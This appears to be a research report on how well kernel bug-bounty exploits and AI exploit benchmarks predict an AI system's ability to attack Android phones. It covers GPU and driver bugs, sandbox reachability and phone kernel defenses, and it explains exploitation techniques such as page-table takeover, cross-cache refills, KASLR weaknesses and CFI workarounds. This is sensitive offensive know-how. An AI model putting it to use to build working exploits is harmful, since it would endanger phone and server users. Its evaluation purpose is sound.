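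One of the powerful commands switches the GPU to a different page table. xploitbengineer used it to point the GPU at a fake table prepared by the app, which gave access to any physical memory. The exploit doesn't depend on the kernel freeing anything, so practice with the kernel's allocator would have helped little in triggering the bug.

Public information would have helped more. Xploitbengineer found the mistake by comparing the April and May versions of the microcode, in which the corrected check was almost the only change. The exploitation method also matched one Hawkes (2020) had published for an earlier Adreno flaw. An AI that could read the microcode and knew about Hawkes's work might exploit this bug even if it did badly on kernelCTF.

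### How long driver exploits take

Project Zero's work on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 gives unusually precise figures for the effort involved. Jenkins spent less than a day reviewing BigWave before finding the bug used in the Pixel 9 chain. The search turned up three bugs, one of which had been reported in February 2024 and was still unfixed in June 2025. Jenkins had already spent about four weeks building a tool to identify which drivers a process can reach.

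The BigWave use-after-free depends on timing. As Project Zero describes it, a program submits a job and waits up to 16 seconds for the result. If enough jobs are ahead of it, the driver's background task may start the job just as the program stops waiting and closes its connection. To exploit the bug, Jenkins refilled the freed memory as a bounty researcher would.

Project Zero (2026) later adapted the chain to the Pixel 10, which doesn't have BigWave but has a new video driver from the same developers. Horn and a colleague found a bug in it after two hours. The driver lets a program access the video chip's control registers, which occupy a small range of physical memory, but it didn't check the size of the range requested. A program could therefore request a range large enough to include the entire kernel. The kernel was always at the same distance from the registers, so an attacker didn't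 need to search for it.

| Stage | Pixel 9 (BigWave) | Pixel 10 (new video driver) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 4 weeks to build the tool | None reported |
| Finding the bug | Less than a day | 2 hours |
| Writing the exploit | 3 weeks | Less than a day |

Using the Pixel 10 bug to read and write kernel memory took five lines of code. An ExploitGym task based on this bug would be close to trivial, because the program that triggers the bug already contains most of the exploit. In the weighted-success example, we lowered the highest possible success rate from 84% to 60% by assuming that the AI does no better on drivers than on other code. If many driver bugs are like the Pixel 10 one, that assumption is wrong, and an AI's bounty score could underestimate how well it would do against phones.

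We can't tell how common such easy bugs are, and not every driver bug is easy to exploit, even for an expert. In the MediaTek research, Jenkins could use one bug to write zeros into the kernel's working memory, but he never managed to build a stronger primitive from it, despite writing a tool to help.

Jenkins did exploit another MediaTek bug, which left a program with a reference to a file object the kernel had freed. Jenkins avoided the usual approach, a cross-cache attack, because an experimental defense called SLAB_VIRTUAL might one day block such attacks on Android. Google already uses that defense on kernelCTF's mitigation instance. Jenkins instead left the file object's memory alone and refilled the memory of a second object that the freed file object still pointed to, using buffers from MediaTek's graphics extension driver. A kernelCTF researcher could use the same idea to get around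 SLAB_VIRTUAL, but would need another source of buffers.

The Pixel 9 chain also required work that bounty tasks don't test. Jenkins had to shrink the kernel exploit from 500 KB to 7 KB so the audio exploit could deliver it. Google's Gemini wrote some of the replacement code, which worked after four or five rounds of corrections. Jenkins thought attackers were probably already using AI this way.

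### Page tables as common ground

Networking and GPU exploits can both give the attacker control of page tables. Many bounty researchers do this with a technique called Dirty Pagetable, in which the attacker arranges for the kernel to reuse a freed page as a page table while the attacker can still change it. Mo did the same thing with the GPU's page tables. Some of the early steps differ, because networking exploits teach researchers about the kernel's allocator, while GPU exploits teach them about hardware and physical memory.

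Notselwyn's exploit for CVE-2024-1086, the nftables bug that ransomware attackers have used, builds on Dirty Pagetable. According to the write-up reposted by Seebug, the exploit works on the kernels of kernelCTF's mitigation instance. *Beyond Control* (2024) describes a general way to turn ordinary heap bugs into access to a freed page. The attacker corrupts one of the kernel's pointers to a page, so that the kernel frees the wrong page. The bug behind Anand's kernelCTF exploit was even more like the Mali bugs, because it let a processor core keep writing to a page that the kernel had reused.

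GPU exploits also use ideas from Dirty Pagetable. After exploiting the Adreno bug, both xploitbengineer and Pazukhin could access any physical memory, but each read or write through the GPU took about a second. They each used this access to change a page table belonging to their own program, and could then access memory at the processor's normal speed.

The following table shows the starting point for exploiting each of ten driver bugs. Exploiting a bug that starts with a freed kernel object takes much the same skills as exploiting a typical bounty bug. The others more directly let the attacker access memory that should be off limits.

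| Driver bug | Known use by attackers | Starts with a freed kernel object |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-38181 (Mali) | Yes | Yes |
| CVE-2023-4211 (Mali) | Yes | Yes |
| CVE-2024-43047 (Qualcomm multimedia) | Yes, probably | Yes |
| CVE-2022-22706 (Mali) | Yes | No |
| CVE-2025-21479 (Adreno) | Yes | No |
| BigWave (Pixel 9) | No | Yes |
| CVE-2023-32832 (MediaTek pictures) | No | Yes |
| CVE-2025-0072 (Mali) | No | No |
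| Video driver (Pixel 10) | No | No |
| CVE-2025-25180 (Imagination GPU) | No | No |

Five of the ten bugs start with a freed object, including three of the five that attackers used. All ten have good public explanations, so the proportions could be quite different among all driver exploits. CVE-2022-22706, part of the chain against Samsung's browser, does not start with a freed object. STAR Labs' *Mali-cious Intent* (2025) explains that it let an app write to memory it should only have been able to read.

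Human experts can learn the unfamiliar parts. Azad (2020), who had worked only on iPhones, exploited a bug in the driver for a Samsung AI chip, starting from a colleague's report. Moving from iPhones to a Samsung driver is probably a bigger change than moving from Linux networking code to the same driver. Azad was already an expert, though, and could experiment on a real phone. Knowledge of the hardware is probably the hardest part to transfer, and people sometimes can't get it from source code. Jin and Bogaard (*Tile-Based Deferred Rooting*) had to work out undocumented GPU behavior by trial and error to exploit the Imagination bug.

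### Why benchmarks leave drivers out

Wang and colleagues run each of their kernel tasks in a virtual machine. Like kernelCTF's, it has no phone hardware, and a driver usually won't start without the chip it controls. They don't give this as their reason for leaving out phone drivers, but it would have been a serious obstacle to including them.

Testing on virtual Android phones can still leave out GPU driver bugs. Shehada and Qian developed their exploits on a virtual phone called Cuttlefish and looked for bugs only in Android's common kernel, which is separate from the drivers for each phone's hardware. Their AI agents therefore had to work within the restrictions on an Android app but never had to exploit a GPU driver. They also adapted some of the finished exploits to real phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded, so a benchmark could use real phones too.

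Running a benchmark on phones at scale would be difficult because it may need hundreds of attempts, many of which will crash the device, and each attempt has to start from a clean system. Developers can start a new copy of a virtual machine each time, but with phones they would need a supply of each model, running software old enough to have the bug, and a way to restore every phone after a failed attempt.

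For some bugs, a simple simulation would probably be enough. Simulating the Pixel 10 bug needs only a driver and a range of memory that stands in for the chip's registers. Jenkins's BigWave exploit deliberately kept the video hardware from doing any work, so a simulated chip that does nothing might suffice. A 2023 hacking contest included a Linux challenge that resembled a Mali driver bug. itaybel's *Dirty Pagetable* explains how to solve it by taking over a page table. Such a challenge tests the later steps of an exploit well, but it leaves out much of what an attacker would need to know about the Mali driver.

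Simulating the Mali page bugs would be harder, because their exploits use the GPU to read and write memory through the altered page table. A simulator for the Adreno bug would have to run Qualcomm's microcode. Reproducing the Imagination bug would probably require a real phone, since developers can't simulate undocumented behavior until someone has discovered it.

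## User namespaces, sandboxes and who can reach a bug

A bounty machine and a real target can have the same kernel bug, but an attacker on the real target may be unable to reach it. KernelCTF gives researchers an ordinary account on a machine where any user can create a user namespace. Many Linux servers and desktops also allow this, but Android apps and the browser processes that display web pages can't create one. An attacker who starts from such an app or process may therefore be unable to use a large part of the bounty corpus.

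### How a user namespace exposes kernel code

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities. NET_ADMIN, for example, lets a program change network settings and firewall rules, and NET_RAW lets it send and receive raw packets. An ordinary user's programs normally have none of these.

A program that creates a user namespace becomes root inside it, with every capability. These capabilities apply only to things that belong to the namespace, so the program can't read other users' files or change the machine's real network settings. But it can create a private network, with its own connections and firewall rules, and use NET_ADMIN there.

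The kernel runs this private network with the same code, and in the same memory, as the real one. Suppose the kernel frees a firewall rule but keeps a pointer to it. Without user namespaces, only an administrator could trigger this bug, and would gain little because they already control the machine. With user namespaces, any user can set up a private firewall, delete a rule and corrupt the memory of the kernel that all users share. Edera, which sells software for isolating containers, complains in *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* that people treat the feature as a protection when its purpose is to give ordinary users root-like powers.

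A program can be root inside a namespace without being root on the machine, and a benchmark has to distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues put the flag on a raw disk device, which a program can't open if it is root only inside a namespace.

Linux distributions keep user namespaces because useful software depends on them. They let people run containers without an administrator's password, and Chrome uses them to isolate web pages from the rest of the system.

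### Bounty exploits that need a user namespace

The packet socket bug Calif described requires NET_RAW, and the netfilter bug OtterSec described requires NET_ADMIN. An ordinary user can get both capabilities from a user namespace.

Network code probably attracts researchers because it lets a user create, connect and delete many kinds of objects in almost any order. Use-after-frees often come from orders the developers didn't expect. Administrators rarely perform operations in those orders when they configure a firewall, so the bugs can go unnoticed for years.

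The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) reports that the researcher Asim Manizada published root exploits that September for four bugs in network code. An ordinary user can exploit three of the bugs, in IPv6 packet authentication, virtual network devices and a protocol for broadband connections, only if user namespaces are available. The fourth, DiagSpill, doesn't need user namespaces but does need a module for SCTP, an uncommon network protocol.

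Google asks kernelCTF researchers to document which namespaces their exploits use and why, but nobody seems to have published what share of entries need a user namespace. Some well-known entries need one and others don't. GhostLock and Bad Epoll seem to be in the second group, because their rewards match the full bonus for avoiding user namespaces. The share has probably changed over time. For example, Google removed one of the main targets for exploits that need NET_ADMIN when it disabled nftables on the LTS instance.

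The share of tasks that need a user namespace could greatly change how we read an AI's score. Suppose that 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks need one, and an AI solves 42 of those and 12 of the other 40. Its overall score is 54%, but it solves only 30% of the tasks that an Android app might be able to reach. Developers could report both scores without writing any new tasks. Wang and colleagues' benchmark already has a setting that turns the creation of user namespaces on or off.

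### What attackers can reach on real systems

This table compares seven positions an attacker might start from. The last three columns show whether the attacker could trigger the traffic scheduling bug CVE-2026-53264, OtterSec's netfilter bug CVE-2024-26809, or GhostLock from each one, on an unpatched kernel that includes the vulnerable code.

| Starting position | Kernel code within reach by default | CVE-2026-53264 | CVE-2024-26809 | GhostLock |
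|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account on Google's COS instance | Ordinary system calls, network administration, io_uring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account on Ubuntu before 24.04 | Ordinary system calls, network administration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account on Ubuntu 24.04 or later | Ordinary system calls | Only with a bypass | Only with a bypass | Yes |
| Account on Debian 11 or later | Ordinary system calls, network administration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
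| Account on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 or later | Ordinary system calls, network administration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary Android app | Core system calls, Binder, GPU driver | No | No | Yes |
| Browser's page-rendering process | A short list of system calls | No | No | Yes in Firefox on Android; may differ elsewhere |

Google's COS instance uses the same kernel settings as its live cloud system, so it is a good model for a server with local accounts. An attacker inside a container may have less access than the table suggests. Docker's default filter, for example, stops programs in a container from creating user namespaces.

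Ubuntu is the main exception among the server systems. Since version 24.04 it has restricted user namespaces with AppArmor, which limits what individual programs may do. An ordinary program can still create a user namespace but gets no useful capabilities inside it. Ubuntu exempts some programs that need those capabilities, such as browsers. In March 2025 the security company Qualys published three ways for a local user to abuse these exemptions, including running their own code through an exempt program. Where one of these still works, an attacker needs only one extra step before using a bounty exploit.

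Debian and Red Hat leave user namespaces available by default. An administrator can turn them off, which The Hacker News lists as a temporary protection against three of Manizada's four bugs. Turning them off will break some software, so many administrators probably leave them on.

On Android, three layers limit what an app can reach. In *OEMpocalypse Now* (2026), Maar explains that each app runs as its own user, that SELinux restricts which devices, files and sockets it can open, and that a filter called seccomp blocks some system calls entirely. Maar's list of what an ordinary app could still reach on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones included memory management, files, futexes (which programs use to make threads wait for each other), timers, basic networking, Binder and the GPU driver, but not firewall administration.

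Other processes on the same phone have different access. Project Zero, for example, reached BigWave from the media decoder. An attacker who took over a system process that manages the phone's network connections would have NET_ADMIN without a user namespace. The "No" entries for Android therefore apply to an attacker who starts from an ordinary app, and a longer exploit chain might still reach those bugs.

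A browser's page-rendering process usually has even less access than an app. The browser typically blocks it from opening most files and devices, and the browser's system-call filter stops it from creating a new user namespace. But such filters can allow features the browser doesn't need, as Chrome's did with the obscure socket feature that Project Zero exploited.

### Two bugs that need network administration

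CVE-2026-53264 is in the code that decides when to send network packets. One part of the kernel could free an entry while another was still reading it. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the exploit needs unprivileged user namespaces and two optional kernel features. The researcher tested it on a desktop running CentOS Stream 9, a close relative of Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

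This exploit needs a user namespace, which is hardly an obstacle for an attacker with an account on a system like that but stops one confined to an Android app. An AI that exploited this bug would have shown a skill that could be useful against many Linux servers and desktops.

Distributions differ in other ways too. The same researcher found two bugs in Linux's performance-monitoring code. Mascellino reports that they affected Red Hat-based and Arch systems but not Debian-based ones, because exploiting them required a permissive performance-monitoring setting. The bugs were also reachable only on physical machines with Intel processors, so a bounty that uses virtual machines could easily miss bugs like these.

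The main limitation of OtterSec's netfilter bug, as with the traffic scheduling bug, is that an ordinary user needs NET_ADMIN to reach it. The same is true of CVE-2024-1086, a similar nftables bug that ransomware attackers have used. So needing a user namespace doesn't make a bounty entry unrealistic. Such entries can be very good guides to attacks on servers, though they are poor guides to attacks from a phone's sandbox.

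### GhostLock

GhostLock is in the kernel's futex code. The kernel can temporarily raise a thread's priority if a more urgent thread is waiting for it. To do this, it records which thread is waiting for which lock. The record is on the waiting thread's kernel stack, the memory the kernel uses while handling that thread's system call.

A thread can ask the kernel to move another, sleeping thread from one lock to another. The kernel cancels the move if it would leave the threads waiting for each other forever. Nebula Security traced a mistake in the cancellation code to a function written for a thread cleaning up after itself. The function cleared the requesting thread's pointer and left the sleeping thread's pointer in place. When the sleeping thread woke up, the kernel reused the part of its stack that had held the old record, but still had a pointer to that record.

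Nebula Security's exploit controlled what replaced the record and used it to write a pointer to an almost arbitrary address, which let it redirect the kernel's execution and gain root. The exploit worked 97% of the time in Nebula's tests, and it could break out of a container.

The bug requires only that the kernel include support for these priority-changing futexes. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) confirms that all of the company's standard kernels contain the affected code. The bulletin also describes systems that don't use the feature as less exposed, but this probably matters little if an attacker can run programs on them, because the attacker's own program can use the feature.

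Independent tests support Nebula's account of how widely the bug could be reached. Orgis (2026) reported in *Linux*, a message to a security mailing list, that Nebula's test program crashed or froze an up-to-date Ubuntu system but did not affect Debian 13 with a newer kernel update. That version of Ubuntu restricts user namespaces, so the result is consistent with GhostLock not needing them. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that administrators had no good way to block the bug without a patch, since programs rely on futexes.

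Reaching the bug does not guarantee a successful attack. *Re*, a message posted to the list from Nebula's account (Vega Agent, 2026), explained that GhostLock doesn't leak kernel addresses, so the exploit needs a separate way around KASLR. Randomizing the position of data in the kernel stack would also limit the exploit's success rate to below 2%. Nebula thought that was good enough protection for a PC or server, but that someone trying to break into a locked-down phone might still find a 2% chance worth taking.

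### GhostLock on phones and in browsers

GhostLock is one of the best examples of a kernelCTF bug that can also be exploited on phones. Shehada and Qian's agents exploited it from an ordinary app on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. Nebula also built its own Android exploit. Mobile Hacking Lab's *Porting ghostlock (CVE-2026-43499) to the Samsung Galaxy A17* describes how that exploit gained root on a Pixel 10 running Android 17.

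Nebula also attacked the phone through a browser. According to Anti-Abuse's *15-Year-Old GhostLock Kernel Bug Lets Local Users Gain Root and Escape Containers*, the chain started with a bug in Firefox for Android, CVE-2026-10702, and used GhostLock to go from the page-rendering process to root. This is stronger evidence that attackers can reach the bug than the kernelCTF flag, because they only need a victim to open a page in a vulnerable browser. It doesn't prove that GhostLock works from every browser, since a browser can allow ordinary futex operations but block the unusual ones the bug needs. Chrome's filter would need its own test.

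It is less clear how many phones the browser attack works on. Maar credits IonStack, Nebula's name for this research, with reaching root on phones from several manufacturers. But a commenter on the forum Hacker News who appears to speak for Nebula said they had tested the demonstration only on a Pixel 10. Another user tried it on three other Android devices; two got stuck restarting and the third switched off. A web page shouldn't be able to do that to a phone, so the attack may well have reached the kernel bug on those devices without taking control.

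Others have adapted the kernel exploit to more phones, with mixed results. Mobile Hacking Lab started from a public version for OnePlus phones and had to replace most of the later steps for a Samsung Galaxy A17, which had the same bug. The adapted exploit gained root in only 13 of 475 attempts, or about 3%.

### Are entries that avoid user namespaces a better guide?

The kernelCTF entries that earned the bonus for avoiding user namespaces are a better guide to attacks on phones than other entries, because an exploit that needs a user namespace can't work from an Android app or a browser's page-rendering process. Wintego and Cytrox exploited socket and epoll bugs from browser sandboxes, so their exploits must have worked without one. On the LTS instance, bonus entries also can't rely on io_uring, which Android apps can't use.

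Exploits that earn the bonus may still be blocked in other ways. DiagSpill needs no user namespace, but Android's SELinux rules probably prevent ordinary apps from opening the SCTP sockets it needs. Shehada and Qian's results suggest that such obstacles are common. Of the 152 bugs their agents tried, only a quarter could be triggered from an app, even though the researchers had already removed bugs whose descriptions said they needed special capabilities and had used an AI model to check that ordinary programs could reach the vulnerable code. Some of these failures may have been the agents' fault, and a larger share of bounty bugs should work, but we shouldn't assume that most bonus entries would work on a phone.

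For attacks on servers, the bonus is a much weaker sign of how realistic an entry is. An attacker with an account on a default Debian or Red Hat system can use exploits that earned the bonus and exploits that didn't. The bonus entries are a somewhat better guide to recent versions of Ubuntu, where the others need a bypass, and to containers that block user namespaces. A benchmark with only bonus entries would leave out bugs like the one that ransomware attackers used.

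The best way to find out how many entries are relevant to phones would be to run each one's trigger program from an ordinary app on a virtual Android phone with a vulnerable kernel. This would take far less work than adapting the full exploits, and it would let benchmark developers select tasks by what an attacker can reach rather than relying on a bounty bonus that Google designed for another purpose.

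## Kernel defenses on Android phones that bounty targets lack

An attacker who can trigger a kernel bug from an Android app still has to get past defenses that make the bug harder to exploit. Phones are better than kernelCTF machines at stopping an attacker from redirecting the kernel's execution. But kernelCTF's mitigation instance protects freed memory better than phones do, and KASLR does little on a Pixel. An attacker adapting a bounty exploit to a phone can therefore often reuse its early steps but often has to replace the last ones.

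| Defense | What it should stop | kernelCTF machines | Pixel phones in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KASLR | Knowing kernel addresses in advance | On | On, but many addresses are predictable |
| Random allocator caches | Refilling freed memory with another type of object | Mitigation instance | Not among the usual defenses |
| SLAB_VIRTUAL | Cross-cache attacks | Mitigation instance | Off |
| Control-flow integrity | Redirecting the kernel's function calls | Has not stopped recent entries | On |
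| Pointer authentication | Forging return addresses | None (an Arm feature) | On |
| Memory tagging in the kernel | Use-after-frees and overflows | None (an Arm feature) | Optional on Pixel 8 and later |
| SELinux | Root acting without limits | Doesn't protect the flag | On |

### How the mitigation instance protects freed memory

To exploit a use-after-free, a bounty researcher usually refills the freed memory with a different type of object. The mitigation instance tries to prevent this. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides, it had two main defenses in 2023, one of which kept variable-size objects apart from fixed-size ones. Attackers like variable-size objects because they can make one to fit almost any freed space.

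The other was SLAB_VIRTUAL, which stops cross-cache attacks, where the attacker gets the kernel to reuse a whole page for something else. Once an address has belonged to one of the allocator's caches, the kernel never uses it for anything outside that cache (Rizzo, 2023, *Prevent cross-cache attacks in the SLUB allocator*). The kernel can still reuse the physical memory, but at a new address, so a stale pointer no longer points to it.

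Google later added random caches. As Calif describes them, the kernel keeps 16 copies of each general-purpose cache and chooses one based on which line of kernel code allocates the memory and a random number set at startup. An attacker's replacement object therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a copy with the freed object, and retrying with the same type of object doesn't help until the machine restarts.

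Attackers can try other object types, though. *Some notes on "Randomized slab caches for kmalloc()"* relays the objection that the copies still mix the kernel's own objects with ones that users control, so an attacker can look for a pair that shares a copy. If each type is assigned to a copy independently, an attacker with ten suitable types has about a 48% chance that at least one shares the target object's copy.

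Researchers have also avoided the defense, and the conference slides show two methods from 2024 entries. One uses objects too large for any cache, which the kernel takes straight from its supply of pages. The other refills the gap with another object allocated by the same line of code, which always uses the same copy.

Calif's packet socket exploit, which beat a newer version of the mitigation instance, used the second method. The bug left the kernel using a freed list of pointers to the pages that hold incoming packets. The exploit filled the freed memory with the equivalent list for outgoing packets. The same line of code allocates both lists from the same cache, so neither random caches nor SLAB_VIRTUAL separated them. The exploit later replaced a pointer in one of these lists and had the kernel share the page it pointed to with the program, which gave the program access to any page of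 kernel memory.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked 121 public Linux exploits against 51 defenses. Of the 68 exploits that rearranged memory within a cache, only 19 could get past random caches. This count may overstate the protection, because it takes the exploits largely as written, and an attacker who met random caches could switch to a cross-cache attack. Konovalov (2025), in *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks*, replied to Alexander Popov, who had tested this on Ubuntu. Random caches and a similar defense blocked simple refills but made Popov's cross-cache attacks "completely stable", apparently because fewer unrelated objects got in the way. Konovalov agreed that without SLAB_VIRTUAL, separating objects like this helps attackers more than it hinders them.

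SLAB_VIRTUAL is still not part of upstream Linux, and a list of Android's kernel defenses by Alibaba Cloud Pandora Lab (2024) includes neither it nor random caches. An AI that exploits the mitigation instance has therefore handled freed memory under harder conditions than it would face on most phones. If it fails only on that instance, it might still be able to handle freed memory on a phone.

### KASLR is weaker on Pixels

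Google doesn't require kernelCTF researchers to defeat KASLR. They can ask for the kernel's position in memory and lose only the reliability bonus. Real attackers don't get this help, so an exploit that relies on it would be incomplete on a phone with effective KASLR.

Pixels don't have effective KASLR. The kernel keeps a second view of all physical memory, called the linear map, in which every byte has a kernel address. Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) found that the linear map always starts at the same address on Arm phones. Android leaves a fairly small range of addresses for it, and Linux reserves the whole range in case someone adds memory while the system is running, which leaves no room to randomize the start. Pixels also load the kernel at the same physical address on every boot, so an attacker can work out the linear-map address of any kernel global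 variable in advance.

These addresses let an attacker read and change data but not run code, because the kernel doesn't allow execution through the linear map. That is enough for most Android exploits, which aim to read and write kernel memory.

The fixed linear map also helps attackers on phones that load the kernel at a random physical address, such as the Samsung Galaxy S25. Jenkins filled about 5 GB of a Galaxy S23's memory from an ordinary program, restarted the phone and repeated this 100 times. The program got some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker could use these pages to place fake kernel data at an address they already know. Jenkins ran all the tests soon after a restart, so the method may be less reliable on a phone that has been on for weeks.

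Jenkins reported both weaknesses, but the Linux and Pixel teams considered them intended behavior. Project Zero and Google's threat analysts had not seen attackers use a hardware timing attack to defeat KASLR on Android. Attackers may not have needed one, since some phones had easier leaks, like the one in the Mali driver that the attackers in the United Arab Emirates used.

An attacker may also need the addresses of objects the kernel allocates while running, which keep changing. In *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks*, Maar found these addresses with over 98% reliability on desktops and kernelCTF machines, and adapted the method to work from an ordinary Android app. So techniques for finding addresses seem to transfer well to phones.

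### Redirecting the kernel's execution

Many kernel objects contain pointers to functions. Bounty exploits often end by overwriting one of these pointers so that the kernel jumps to code the attacker chose. The attacker usually can't add new code to the kernel, so they chain short pieces of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming (ROP).

The Bad Epoll exploit ended this way on both the LTS and COS instances, according to the researcher's description, which Schaumann (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*.

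Android uses control-flow integrity (CFI) to prevent this. Before the kernel calls a function through a pointer, it checks that the pointer leads to the start of a function of the expected type. A pointer to the middle of a function, where most useful ROP pieces are, fails the check. Of the 70 exploits in Hu and colleagues' collection that redirected the kernel's execution, only four or six could get past CFI (the paper gives both numbers). At least 64, or 91%, would need a different final stage to work on a phone.

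Pointer authentication protects return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function finishes. The processor signs each address with a secret key and checks the signature before using it. Only two of the 121 exploits first gained control by overwriting a return address, but ROP also depends on false return addresses, so pointer authentication could still stop an exploit that bypassed CFI. Android phones whose processors lack it generally keep a protected second copy of the return addresses instead.

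CFI limits what attackers can do with function pointers, but they can still exploit them. On the Pixel 9, Project Zero could replace file-handling functions only with other file-handling functions. Project Zero's Jenkins replaced some entries in the kernel's function table for Android's shared-memory files with functions meant for configuration files. The two sets of functions interpret the same record differently. One let Jenkins store an address in the record, and the other treated that address as the place to read or write. This gave Jenkins reliable access to kernel memory without breaking CFI's rules. Jenkins had learned the technique from a real attack.

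An attacker can also get around CFI by changing the kernel's code, which CFI assumes stays the same. Hu and colleagues point out that attacks on page tables break this assumption. The Pixel 10 driver bug broke it more directly, since Project Zero could overwrite any kernel function through the memory the driver shared. An AI that has learned to take over page tables on bounty tasks would have a good way around CFI on a Pixel, unlike one that always finishes with ROP.

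### What happens after the first kernel write

On an ordinary Linux machine, one small write to kernel memory can be enough for an attacker to become root. The kernel sometimes runs a helper program as root, for example to load a module, and stores the path to that program as text in its memory. The attacker changes the path to point to their own program, then does something that triggers the helper. The kernel runs the attacker's program as root, and CFI doesn't prevent this because no function pointer has changed.

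Linux has a defense that makes the kernel always use one fixed helper, but Hu and colleagues judged that 15 of the 24 exploits with this kind of ending could get past it. Android's stricter standard kernel settings leave the fixed path empty, so the kernel doesn't run a helper at all. An attacker could still overwrite the old path, which is at a predictable address in a Pixel 9's memory, but the kernel wouldn't run the program it named. SELinux would be a further obstacle because it limits which files privileged processes can execute.

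Jenkins instead changed the Pixel 9's kernel data to switch SELinux to the mode that blocks nothing and to give a new process the credentials of the system's first process, which runs as root. On a kernelCTF machine, the credential change alone would normally be enough. The SELinux step on a Pixel takes little extra work once an attacker can read and write kernel memory freely.

Samsung makes this harder with Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP), the layer that Wintego's customers had to bypass. RKP runs in a hypervisor, software with more privileges than the kernel, and makes the kernel's code, page tables and process credentials read-only. The kernel can change them only through the hypervisor, so an attacker who can write to ordinary kernel memory can't replace a program's credentials just by overwriting them. RKP also makes it harder to take over a page table, another technique bounty researchers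 favor.

Both attackers and researchers have found ways around RKP. Wintego's exploit bypassed it, while Cytrox's epoll exploit may not have needed to, because it ran the attackers' code inside processes that were already privileged. GitHub's *The Android kernel mitigations obstacle race* (2022) describes a bypass that used a single bug in Qualcomm's graphics driver to disable SELinux and run commands as root on a Galaxy Z Flip3. The phones in these cases are several years old, and Samsung may have strengthened RKP since.

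Hu and colleagues left RKP out of their study, so we don't know how many public exploits it would stop.

### Memory tagging

Arm's memory tagging feature, MTE, could block many bounty exploits at an earlier stage. It gives each 16-byte piece of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in pointers to it. The kernel changes the tag when it frees the memory, so if it later uses an old pointer, the tags usually don't match and the processor reports an error.

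In synchronous mode, the processor stops the access before it can do damage. In asynchronous mode, it reports the error slightly later, which slows the phone less but may leave an attacker time to continue. Suppose an exploit must use a stale pointer twice, as in the invented watch-record example, and the attacker can't learn the tags. If the tags are random, both accesses succeed about once in 256 attempts, and most failures would probably crash the phone.

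Most Android phones don't have this protection in the kernel. The Pixel 8 was the first Pixel to support MTE, and kernel use has been optional on Pixels running their standard software. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixels, uses MTE in the kernel. One participant in *Bad Epoll CVE affecting Android*, a GrapheneOS forum discussion, expected MTE to catch Bad Epoll.

That may be right, but it isn't certain. Linux applies MTE in the kernel through KASAN, its memory error detector. The researcher who found Bad Epoll reported that the bug's first bad write usually doesn't trigger KASAN. But the exploit later uses a freed file object, which MTE might well catch.

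The known ways around MTE mostly involve drivers. GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* (2024) exploited a mistake in how the Mali driver manages memory. GitHub reported that the newer Mali exploit, in which an app kept access to pages the driver had freed, also worked on a Pixel 8 with kernel MTE enabled. The app and the GPU used the freed pages directly, so the kernel never had to follow a pointer with the wrong tag. In *AI Accelerated Exploiting*, Jheng and Pan (2025) attacked an MTE-enabled Pixel through its signal-processing chip, which could write to memory that the app was only allowed to read.

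KernelCTF covers none of these drivers. If phone makers enable MTE in the kernel more widely, it will probably stop more of the use-after-frees that bounty researchers rely on than of the driver bugs that avoid tag checks. Bounty exploits would then become a worse guide to attacks on phones, even if neither researchers nor attackers changed what they looked for. But MTE wouldn't stop every bounty technique. Maar's method of finding addresses still works with MTE on and can sometimes reveal a pointer's tag.

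### What the leaked Cellebrite tables show

Some evidence about GrapheneOS comes from the phone-unlocking company Cellebrite. 404 Media's *Someone Snuck Into a Cellebrite Microsoft Teams Call* reports that in October 2025 an uninvited participant took a screenshot of a table showing which Pixels the company could unlock. The table is probably genuine, because 404 Media reviewed the material and had verified earlier leaks about phone-unlocking tools. Android Authority reports that Cellebrite could get some data from ordinary Pixels that their owners hadn't yet unlocked.

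An earlier table, from February 2025, was more favorable to GrapheneOS. A participant in the forum discussion *Updated Cellebrite Google Pixel Matrix Leak February 2025* wrote that Pixels running GrapheneOS were the only devices Cellebrite explicitly listed as unaffected by its exploits.

The tables suggest that GrapheneOS's defenses as a whole work well against this vendor, but they give little evidence about MTE. Another participant in the discussion credited the system's USB protections. The exploit that Cellebrite's customers used in Serbia came through the USB port, so blocking the port would have stopped it regardless of the kernel's defenses. An attack that began in a browser would better test those defenses, but the tables don't cover one.

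### Which bounty techniques still work on phones

This table gives a rough judgment for each main technique, assuming the attacker can already trigger a suitable bug and MTE is off in the kernel.

| Bounty technique | On a Pixel | On a Samsung phone |
|---|---|---|
| Refilling freed memory, including cross-cache attacks | Works | Works |
| Finding kernel addresses | Easier than on a bounty machine | Works, sometimes with more effort |
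| Taking over page tables | Works | RKP makes it harder |
| Redirecting execution with ROP | CFI usually blocks it | CFI usually blocks it |
| Replacing the helper program's path | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replacing a process's credentials | Works, but SELinux needs a further step | RKP blocks the direct method |

The Bad Epoll exploit, for example, starts with a bad write of eight bytes, uses that to free a file object that is still in use, and then refills the object's memory with a cross-cache attack. The attacker can then read any kernel memory. A phone's default defenses shouldn't prevent any of these steps, but the ROP at the end would need to be replaced. In July 2026, almost five months after reporting the bug, the researcher could trigger it on a Pixel 10 but hadn't finished an exploit that gained root. The delay may have had causes other than the phone's defenses, such as the difficulty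 of getting the timing right on a different processor.

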